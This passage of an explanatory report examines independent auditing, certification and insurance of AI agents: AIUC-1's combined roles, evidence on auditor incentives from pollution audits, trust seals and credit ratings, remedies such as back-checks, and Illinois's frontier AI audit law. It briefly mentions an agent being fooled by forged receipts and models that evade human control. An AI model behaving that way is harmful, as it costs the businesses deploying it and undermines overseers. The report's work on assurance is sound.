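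The vendor's freedom to choose its auditor makes this worse. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular weak control. A vendor that hires the first firm it calls has a 20% chance of getting the control through. If it talks to three firms first and can tell which, if any, would overlook the control, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The auditors are all equally careful on average, so the increase comes entirely from the vendor's ability to choose.

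### AIUC's place in the chain

AIUC runs all the tests of the agent's behaviour, so the vendor cannot shop around for a tester. This is an advantage, but it also makes the scheme depend heavily on AIUC, which does more of the work itself than any single body does under the older schemes.

| Task | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AIUC | ISO and its partner body IEC | AICPA |
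| Checks the auditors | AIUC | National accreditation bodies | Peer reviewers and state licensing boards |
| Examines the vendor's controls | An accredited auditor | A certification body | An accountant |
| Tests the agent's behaviour | AIUC | Nobody, unless the vendor arranges it | Nobody, unless the vendor arranges it |
| Makes the final decision | AIUC | The certification body | The accountant |
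| Sells insurance linked to the result | AIUC, with partner insurers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Pays for the audit | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |

SOC 2 does not keep every role apart either, since the AICPA writes the criteria and also administers the peer review programme.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles a more serious problem than the vendor's freedom to choose its auditor and the audit's scope. He compares it to credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the rating agencies. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that the combination creates conflicts of interest at every step.

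This could happen with the refund agent. If the agent's test results are borderline, AIUC can delay the customer's certificate and perhaps lose an insurance sale, or it can decide that the failures were not serious. If the agent later fails a quarterly retest, AIUC has to decide what happens to the certificate, and Mindgard found no published procedure for that. None of this shows that AIUC has skewed a result, and neither Zeltser nor Mindgard claims that it has.

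AIUC's founders answer that it has a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit it directly through its insurance business. In its July 2026 submission to the FSB, AIUC also disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance. It said that financial firms should be free to use other frameworks, as long as the assessor's independence and conflicts of interest are transparent. That condition is sensible, and AIUC meets part of it by stating openly who does what. To check the rest, a retailer can ask whether the people who grade the tests answer to anyone with a sales or insurance target.

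Zeltser advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, which seems fair for such a new scheme.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for certifiers, acknowledges that a certifier's impartiality is threatened because its income comes from its clients, but it allows the arrangement. It is much stricter about advice. It bans certifiers from selling consultancy and recognizes a waiting period of at least two years before a certifier takes on a client that a related company has advised. If AIUC still helps vendors close their gaps, it could be testing its own advice a few weeks later. For example, if AIUC's staff recommended capping card refunds but did not think of bank transfers, its testers might well overlook them too.

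Schellman says that it works only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant, and that no conflicts of interest affect its conclusions. Separating auditing from consulting is useful, but it does not remove every conflict, because the auditor still wants its client to hire it again next year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has yet measured how such incentives affect audits of AI agents. The best evidence on how they affect audits in general comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where certain plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as AI vendors do.

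*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial run with the regulator at 473 of these plants. About half of the plants carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the visits. In the second year, the researchers also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

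Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error because honest errors would fall on both sides. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives were at fault, not just a few bad firms. Plants audited under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

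The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without repeat measurements.

Audits of AI agents resemble the Gujarat audits in some respects. In both markets the audited company picks and pays the auditor, and benefits from a clean report that outsiders can't easily check. But the Gujarat limit was a number, and a second team could check whether a reading was false. AIUC-1 sets no pass mark for most behaviour, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the refund agent passed, and a lenient result would be harder to expose than a false pollution reading. The plants also faced legal penalties for pollution, whereas a vendor without an AIUC-1 certificate mainly risks losing sales. The net effect of these differences is unclear, so the gap between 7% and 59% is not a sound basis for estimating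 how many AI certificates are undeserved.

If the vendor keeps a copy of the software version that AIUC tested, a second team can run the same scenarios on it months later, whereas nobody can remeasure a factory's emissions from last year.

### Website trust seals

A lax certificate can also attract untrustworthy customers. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals they had bought from private organizations, which vouched for how the sites treated visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked certified sites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited sites, tested their downloads for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

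SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known seal, as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. A visitor who took the seal as a good sign would therefore have been slightly worse off than one who ignored it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dubious shops gain much more from a seal than well-known ones do, so if the certifier checks very little, dubious sites will be over-represented among its customers.

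A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that held it were somewhat more trustworthy than average. Sites paid for both seals, so payment alone does not make a certificate worthless. How much the certifier checks also matters, perhaps more.

On this evidence AIUC-1 should do better than TRUSTe did, because a vendor with a badly designed refund agent has to get it through thousands of hostile tests. The risk is greater for requirements that documents alone can satisfy, and for schemes such as STAR for AI Level 1, in which no outsider checks the vendor's answers. A researcher could quite easily repeat Edelman's comparison by attacking certified and uncertified agents with the same scenarios and seeing whether the certified ones resist better. Buyers would learn more about AIUC-1 from such a study than from any of the announcements so far.

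AIUC promises quarterly retests, but buyers need a way to confirm that they take place. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its annual recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. AIUC could let buyers check by publishing the date of every retest.

### Credit ratings

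Many studies bear on Zeltser's comparison with credit ratings. Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the period between the two switches as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was strongest.

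This evidence is unusually direct because it compares ratings of the same bond. It does not prove that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) covers 916 collateralized debt obligations, bundles of loans or bonds that banks cut into slices and sold to investors. A leading agency used a model to decide how much of each bundle deserved the top AAA rating, but it often allowed a larger AAA slice than the model implied. The bundles that received the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

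AI testers have even more room for judgment than the agency had, because each vendor sets its own severity scale. If a tester rates a borderline failure "high" instead of "critical", the vendor can truthfully announce that testing found nothing critical. Reports should therefore record who set each severity rating and whether it changed after discussions with the vendor.

The comparison with rating agencies has limits. Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaults, so researchers can check old ratings against what happened. There is no public record of how often certified agents fail in use, so a lenient auditor could go unnoticed for longer than a lenient rating agency. The agencies also got a very large share of their business in these bundles from a few investment banks. Most AI vendors are too small to have that much influence over an auditor, though a company with dozens of agents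 might.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies raised their ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting default. This makes AIUC's position harder to judge, because accrediting more testing firms alongside AIUC might not cure the "correlated false confidence" that AIUC warned the FSB about. If vendors can choose among the firms, the firms may compete to be lenient, as rating agencies seem to have done. More firms would help only if someone other than the vendor chose among them.

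### Quick SOC 2 reports

Most of the firms that now audit agents also sell SOC 2 examinations, and members of their own profession have worried about the quality of those examinations. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted the chair and several members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, who complained about software companies that collect a client's evidence automatically and promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. These companies can't sign a SOC 2 report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, that can. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

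Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said any five reports from such a source can be identical except for the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, said the software companies try to dictate how accountants conduct examinations without understanding the professional standards. A rushed report may also rely too heavily on accepting the client's answers to questions.

These critics work for established firms that charge more, so they have something to lose. The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and Linton agrees that their tools are useful for gathering evidence. An accountant who can connect directly to the client's system has better evidence than one who collects screenshots. The risk arises when a contract moves decisions about scope, timing, fees, evidence or professional judgment from the accountant to the software company,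 according to the AICPA ethics commentary summarized in *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*, a post on the security company Bright Defense's blog.

The AICPA has since acted on the complaint, so it is harder to dismiss as rivalry. In a May 2026 alert, its Peer Review Board told the accountants who review other firms' work how to look for the problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm that gives every client the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests has not designed the examination around each client's risks, and its work does not meet professional standards. Reviewers should ask about a firm's software partners and whether its timetables are realistic. If they see warning signs, they may select several reports, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with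 earlier years.

Checking a single file could never reveal copying, because the reviewer would have nothing to compare it with. If 60% of a firm's reports come from one template, a random selection of five will include at least two of them about 91% of the time. If the share is 30%, the chance falls to 47%, so a firm that copies only for its lowest-paying clients has a fair chance of avoiding detection. A firm that fails the review may have to revise its quality system or pay an outsider to review its finished reports.

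Neither article says how many SOC 2 reports are poor, and the AICPA may not know. But they show that licensed accountants with an ethics code can come under pressure to do less thorough work once buyers treat a report as a formality. The same could happen with AIUC-1 if large customers begin to demand the certificate without reading the report behind it. A retailer considering two vendors with the same auditor can compare their AIUC-1 reports, as a peer reviewer would. If one vendor's agent pays refunds and the other's only answers questions, the two reports should be quite different.

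### Assessors who take no fee

The problem is different for assessors of frontier models, because not all of them are paid by developers. METR says it does not accept payment from AI developers for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access to models and free computing credits. Government institutes such as UK AISI run on public money. Irregular is a business, and developers are natural customers for its tests.

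An assessor that refuses fees avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends on the developer's goodwill. No law required OpenAI to let METR into its offices after the Hugging Face attack, and METR can't do this work if developers stop inviting it. METR took no payment for that investigation but admitted that it still had a reason to be tactful. Free computing credits have a similar but smaller effect, because an assessor that plans its research around them will find them hard to give up.

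Publication rights probably matter more than fees. An assessor that took $500,000 from a developer but could publish anything it liked would be in a stronger position than an unpaid one whose report the developer could block. Readers could see the paid assessor's findings and judge them in light of the payment. Anthropic's decision to give up its right to block METR's assessments therefore does more for independence than the absence of a fee.

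People also move between these organizations. Insurance Journal reported that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, had been METR's chief operating officer. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, formerly headed policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's funders include AIUC, and it accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers.

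So few people understand frontier models well that a ban on moving between AI developers and auditing organizations would leave hardly anyone to do the audits. People who have worked at a developer also know which records to ask for. But an auditor who hopes to work for OpenAI may hesitate to embarrass it. American law addresses the same risk in financial audits by making members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client. Organizations that audit frontier models could adopt a similar rule and publish a list of staff who own shares in the companies they audit.

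Under the leading proposals for licensing verifiers, AI developers would still typically choose and pay their verifiers, as Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers and funds AVERI, says in its newsletter *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that its model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter apart. That would fix the overlap of roles that worries AIUC's critics.

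### Ways to make auditors more independent

**Random assignment.** AIUC could introduce random assignment fairly quickly for the audit of controls, because it already decides which firms may do the work. A vendor would apply to AIUC, which would randomly choose an accredited auditor with the right skills and no other business with the vendor. Vendors could no longer shop for a relaxed auditor, and an auditor that reported a failed control would no longer risk losing the next year's contract. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its pollution audits in 2015.

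Random assignment would be less convenient for vendors, because a firm that already does a vendor's SOC 2 examination can reuse much of the evidence for AIUC-1, while a randomly chosen firm would have to start afresh. Vendors could also leave for a scheme that let them choose their auditor, so random assignment may be hard to maintain in a voluntary market unless large buyers insist on it. It also wouldn't change AIUC's own position as tester and certifier.

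In Gujarat, auditors' pay came from a central pool and never depended on whether the plant passed. For AI agents, a levy on certified vendors could fund the pool, and an independent body could set the fee and pay the auditors. The fee has to cover a proper audit, or auditors will skip parts of the work even without pressure from the client.

Buyers could also pool their own money. If 40 retailers use the same refund agent, each could contribute $2,000 towards an $80,000 audit, choose the firm together and all receive the report. AIUC itself encourages authorities and industry to develop pooled assurance for suppliers that many financial firms share. But a 41st retailer would benefit from the audit without paying, and if enough retailers wait for others to pay, nobody commissions it. An industry association could avoid this problem by including the audits in its membership fee.

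Research on credit ratings suggests that even a few audits paid for by buyers could improve the audits that vendors pay for. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of companies became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate the same companies. An auditor hired by the refund agent's vendor might likewise be more careful if it knew that the retailers had hired their own auditor for the same agent.

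In a **back-check**, a second team repeats part of the work for a random sample of audits. The sample can be small if the penalty is large. Suppose leniency keeps a client that brings the auditor $30,000 of profit a year for three years, $90,000 in total. If getting caught would cost the auditor an accreditation worth $2 million, leniency loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 4.5%. Back-checking one audit in ten, with a team that spots half of the lenient ones, gives a 5% chance.

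For an auditor whose accreditation is worth only $500,000, the chance would have to exceed 18%, which means back-checking more than a third of its audits. Firms that do little AIUC-1 work should be back-checked more often because they have less to lose. AIUC's witness audits can't replace back-checks, because the auditor knows it is being watched. Peer review is closer to a back-check, but the reviewers mostly read the accountant's files and do not go back to the client to repeat the tests.

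This remedy seems the most promising of those here for AI agents. The vendor can still choose its auditor, and the remedy can also cover AIUC's tests if the second team comes from outside AIUC. It requires a preserved copy of the tested agent and a stated threshold for each serious kind of failure, or the two teams will argue about what counts as a pass.

Vendors have a fair reason to keep parts of an audit report private, because a detailed description of a successful attack would help the next attacker. They could still publish the scope, the version of the standard, the auditor's name, and the number of failures at each severity in the first and last rounds of testing. Researchers could then look for results clustered just below the limit, the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If dozens of vendors set their limit at 1% of conversations and most reported between 0.9% and 1%, someone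 should check how the graders reached those figures.

When publication is voluntary, a vendor that fails an assessment can keep the result to itself. Medical researchers dealt with a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they begin. AIUC or the Cloud Security Alliance could list each assessment when it starts, so that buyers would notice one that never finished. The vendor might have dropped out because it ran short of money rather than because it was failing, but a buyer would know to ask.

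The auditors' own records could be public too. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, recommends that the bodies overseeing assurance providers keep public registers of members, handle complaints and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. If AIUC did this, the public could find out when an auditor lost its accreditation.

**Liability.** An auditor that might have to compensate the retailer for a careless report would have a reason to resist pressure from the vendor. Courts in the United States have been wary of imposing such liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for mere negligence to a lender that had relied on their report but had no dealings with them. The court feared that auditors would otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of people. Other states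 give more protection to people who rely on a report, but a retailer still may not be able to sue.

Proving carelessness would also be difficult. An agent can pass 3,000 tests and still make a costly mistake the next day, so a failure in use is not evidence that the auditor was careless. The retailer would need to show that a competent auditor would have read the code or tried a forged receipt, and the profession has hardly begun to settle what competence requires in auditing agents. A small audit firm may also be unable to pay a large claim. Partnership on AI suggests requiring assurance providers to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies.

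If liability became too heavy, auditors might turn away risky agents or narrow their conclusions until their reports contained very little information. As a more modest step, a retailer with enough bargaining power can ask the auditor for a reliance letter before signing with the vendor. In this short agreement, the auditor accepts that the retailer will depend on the report and usually caps its liability at a fixed sum.

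## Insurance tied to certification

A certifier that also insures an AI agent should have a stronger reason to be careful than an auditor that a retailer might sue, because the certifier pays whenever the agent fails, even if no one can prove carelessness. AIUC's founders use this argument to answer critics of their company's many roles. They reason that if AIUC certified a refund agent that accepts forged receipts, the claims would cost the company more than it earned from the certificate.

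*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers have reason to find out which safeguards work, and to use auditors to screen out clients that lack them, because they lose money if they cover a badly run client. Assurance firms, by contrast, have no financial stake that grows with the risk they assess. The lead author works for AIUC and the company's founders are among the co-authors, so this is partly a seller's argument, though staff of several insurers, universities and AI developers also contributed.

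### The precedent in fire insurance

The usual precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which American property insurers founded in 1894 because electrical equipment was starting fires. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Its mark became a common test of whether a product was insurable, and electrical codes later required certified products for some uses.

Trout and colleagues give a more recent example, a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring sparks. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the devices in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Much else about American homes changed in those years, so the devices can't explain the whole decline, but insurers' worry clearly led to a private standard and then to law.

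UL tested products but, unlike AIUC, sold no insurance. The insurers that funded it were already paying for fires, so lenient certification would have cost them money. Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn quickly which products caused them. A toaster also stays the same after UL has tested it, but a vendor can change an agent's model in an afternoon.

Insurers have not always made their clients safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs the benefits of insurers' checks against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. It cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout expects insurance to do the most good against catastrophes and much less for small risks and faulty products, where customers already punish careless sellers.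 A wrongful refund is a small loss from a faulty product, so by his analysis the refund agent is one of the weaker cases for relying on an insurer.

Cyber insurance is the closest recent comparison. Trout and colleagues compare insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims. When ransomware surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They take this as a sign that careful insurers reduce losses. This is weak evidence, because ranking insurers by their results produces a gap even if they differ only in luck, and a careful insurer may have picked safer clients. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm.

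### What insurers sell for agents

AIUC offers AI vendors and their customers liability cover whose price and availability depend on the audit results, as Insurance Journal reported at its launch. It markets limits of up to $50 million, the highest figure Trout and colleagues give for standalone AI policies. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first to use the cover in February 2026, after AIUC certified its agents. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) gives an agent that misinforms a customer as an example of an insurable risk.

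Armilla, a specialist in AI liability, sells a rival policy with limits of up to $25 million per organization (Armilla, 2026). According to Beinsure, the policy covers losses from hallucinations and declining performance, harmful outputs such as defamation, leaks of confidential data, and agents' mistakes in decisions, tool use and escalation. Armilla tests a client's models before covering them. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications, and that the much larger Munich Re covers both companies that design AI models and companies that use them.

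It could be unclear whether cyber or AI insurance covers a loss from a forged receipt, because the fraudster attacked a computer system but the agent's poor judgment caused the loss. If a retailer bought the two policies from different insurers, each insurer could argue that the other should pay. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer sell a combined product for such cases, with rules set in advance for dividing a loss between the cyber policy and the AI policy (Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*).

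### What general insurers exclude

Most companies have no AI insurance policy and rely on general policies written before AI agents existed. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the wording neither includes nor excludes AI. AIUC's researchers estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

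General insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording (and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001), issued optional exclusions for generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main forms. One excludes AI-related claims for both bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The other excludes only those for advertising injury. Their definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content or responses, which would include the refund agent.

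The insurer WR Berkley proposed broader wording that would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but told them it had no immediate plans to do so. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI.

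Specialist AI policies can have exclusions too. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, including its hallucinations, because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once. For a vendor that rents its model, this exclusion could remove much of the cover it wanted. Suppose the refund agent invents a 90-day return period and pays out on it. The insurer might blame the model, while the vendor blames its own badly written instructions, which the policy covers. Trout and colleagues admit that such disputes are often impossible to settle without detailed logs. The retailer should check the vendor's policy for this exclusion before relying on it.

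### Who bears the loss

The founders' argument works only if AIUC itself loses money when a certified agent fails, but the public evidence suggests that other companies would bear most of the loss. AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs says that unnamed "leading insurers" offer the policy. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), an automated summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, also says that traditional insurers back the cover.

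AIUC's funding is also too small to cover a single $50 million claim. It launched with $15 million, and *AIUC $40m*, a commentator's short post, puts its funding at $40 million (Neely, 2026). AIUC therefore almost certainly places the risk with other insurers, as Armilla does. Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that issues policies on behalf of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, and it names Chaucer as one of them (Armilla, 2025).

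AIUC may still bear some of the cost of claims. Firms that sell policies for insurers sometimes keep a small share of the risk, or earn a commission that shrinks when claims are high. AIUC does not appear to have disclosed whether it does either, so a retailer that wants to rely on the founders' argument would need to ask.

The insurers behind the policy have money at risk. They could study AIUC's tests, demand stricter ones or withdraw their backing, but it is uncertain whether they will. Cyber insurers pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, and Trout and colleagues criticize those reinsurers for tolerating lax checks on clients.

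### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a certifier earns $100,000 a year from a client whose agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 million in harm. The certifier also insures the agent, with cover capped at $5 million. Its expected payout is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000, so it expects to make $50,000 a year by certifying the agent. The expected harm is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, so the certifier would refuse if it had to pay for all of the harm.

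If the certifier passes 90% of the insured risk to other insurers, its expected payout falls to $5,000 and its expected profit rises to $95,000. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected profit if the certifier keeps all the insured risk | Expected profit if it passes on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| Cap raised to $50 million | −$400,000 | $50,000 |
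| Failure happens four times, with the cap applied to each loss | −$100,000 | $80,000 |
| Failure happens four times, with the cap applied to the year's total | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| Failure also costs the certifier $10 million in future business | −$50,000 | −$5,000 |

A certifier that keeps all the risk loses money by certifying once the cap exceeds $10 million, so a higher cap gives it a good reason to refuse. A certifier that keeps only a tenth of the risk still profits from certifying, even if the policy covers the whole $50 million. With that much cover, it would have to keep more than 20% of the risk for refusing to be the better choice. A buyer therefore can't learn much about AIUC's incentives from its advertised limit without knowing what share of the risk AIUC keeps.

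When losses repeat, the payout depends on how the policy counts them. If 500 customers use the same forged receipt, the insurer may treat their refunds as one loss with one cap or as 500 separate losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

Damage to reputation is the only change in the table that makes certifying unprofitable in both columns, because a certifier can't pass it on to another insurer. It may be AIUC's strongest reason to be strict. But a certifier's reputation suffers only if the public hears about the failure and connects it with the certificate. If that happens half the time, the expected reputational cost falls from $100,000 to $50,000, and certifying becomes profitable again for a certifier that has passed on most of its risk.

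The example assumes that the other insurers charge the same for a risky agent as for a safe one. If they knew about the 1% chance of failure, they would charge at least $45,000 for their share, and the certifier would gain nothing by passing that share on. In practice, they may know little about the agent beyond the certifier's own test results.

The cap also weakens the certifier's incentive to require repairs. Suppose the vendor could halve the risk with a $60,000 repair. This would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the certifier only $25,000, or $2,500 if it has passed on 90% of the risk. A certifier that feared losing the client might well not insist on the repair.

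### What a premium can tell a buyer

A low premium could still give the retailer a second opinion on the agent. Trout and colleagues outline how an insurer might calculate the premium. The insurer multiplies the cost of a typical failure by the chance of one and by how much the client uses the agent. It then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and adds a profit margin.

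Suppose 0.1% of the refund agent's 2,000 daily conversations end in a wrongful refund, averaging $100 each. That makes 730 errors a year and a loss of $73,000. If the insurer takes 20% of the premium as profit and makes no other adjustments, the premium would be $91,250.

Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the 0.1% failure rate. Trout and colleagues recommend estimating it from tests of the agent. The premium would then reflect the test results, including any mistakes in them. An agent that passes all of 3,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 1.5% if similar scenarios tend to fail together. At that rate, the same formula gives a premium of about $1.4 million.

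An insurer would eventually correct a bad estimate using claims data, but slowly when failures are rare. If 100 insured agents each have a 1% yearly chance of a major failure, there is a 37% chance that none fails in a given year. The insurer would need about 300 agent-years without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, and by then most of the agents would be running on different models.

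Insurers have sometimes priced new risks well with little data. Nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. But these insurers employed their own engineers and inspected the plants, and a reactor changes much less from year to year than an AI agent does.

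Shared models make a good claims record even less informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the market for business access to models. Suppose an insurer has 200 policies, each capped at $5 million and each with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If the failures are independent, it pays an average of two claims, or $10 million, a year. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its premiums could look too high throughout.

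Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, AI Central reports. The industry fears thousands of simultaneous claims. Vendors can reduce this danger by keeping a second supplier's model ready. If insurers instead exclude failures of the underlying model, the premium no longer reflects that risk.

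Premiums also leave out harm that nobody will claim for. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1,000 honest customers who are each owed $40. They lose $40,000 in total, but hardly any will sue over $40, so the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to charge for the harm. Liability insurance pays outsiders who bring successful claims, but only up to the cap. In the earlier example, the victims of a $50 million failure would have to recover the other $45 million from the vendor, which may not have it.

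There seem to be no published figures on claims or losses under AIUC's or Armilla's policies. Lawsuits give only a rough idea of the claims that might follow. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% on the year before. The solar company Wolf River Electric is demanding at least $110 million from Google over false statements in its AI search summaries, though this is not a paid loss. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their numbers of AI policies, premiums and loss ratios, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. Those totals would show whether insurers lose money on AI. AIUC or its insurers would also have to publish separate results for certified and uncertified agents to show whether certification makes a difference.

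## Laws and agreements that call for audits

A law can make outside audits compulsory, whereas a vendor can avoid an insurer's demand for outside testing by going without insurance. Very few laws require such audits yet, and those that do rarely cover vendors like the seller of the refund agent. Most of the new rules apply to frontier developers or their auditors.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's safety law for frontier AI requires an outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act do not. Illinois was the third American state, after those two, to adopt a comprehensive law of this kind, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the three laws use much the same definitions and thresholds. Cooley's *Illinois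 SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists duties that such laws commonly include, such as transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports, all of which developers write themselves.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, in early July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. The refund agent's vendor rents its model, so the duty would not apply to the vendor, however large it grew.

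From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds (which the developer sets), the security of model weights and the risks of internal use.

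Illinois does not license or register these auditors. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly be excluded, but it is less clear whether the term covers Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic or the free computing credits that METR accepts from developers.

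The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material but generally must describe the kind of material it removed and why.

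The developer sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act does not require the developer to send the full version, so state officials may see no more than the public does.

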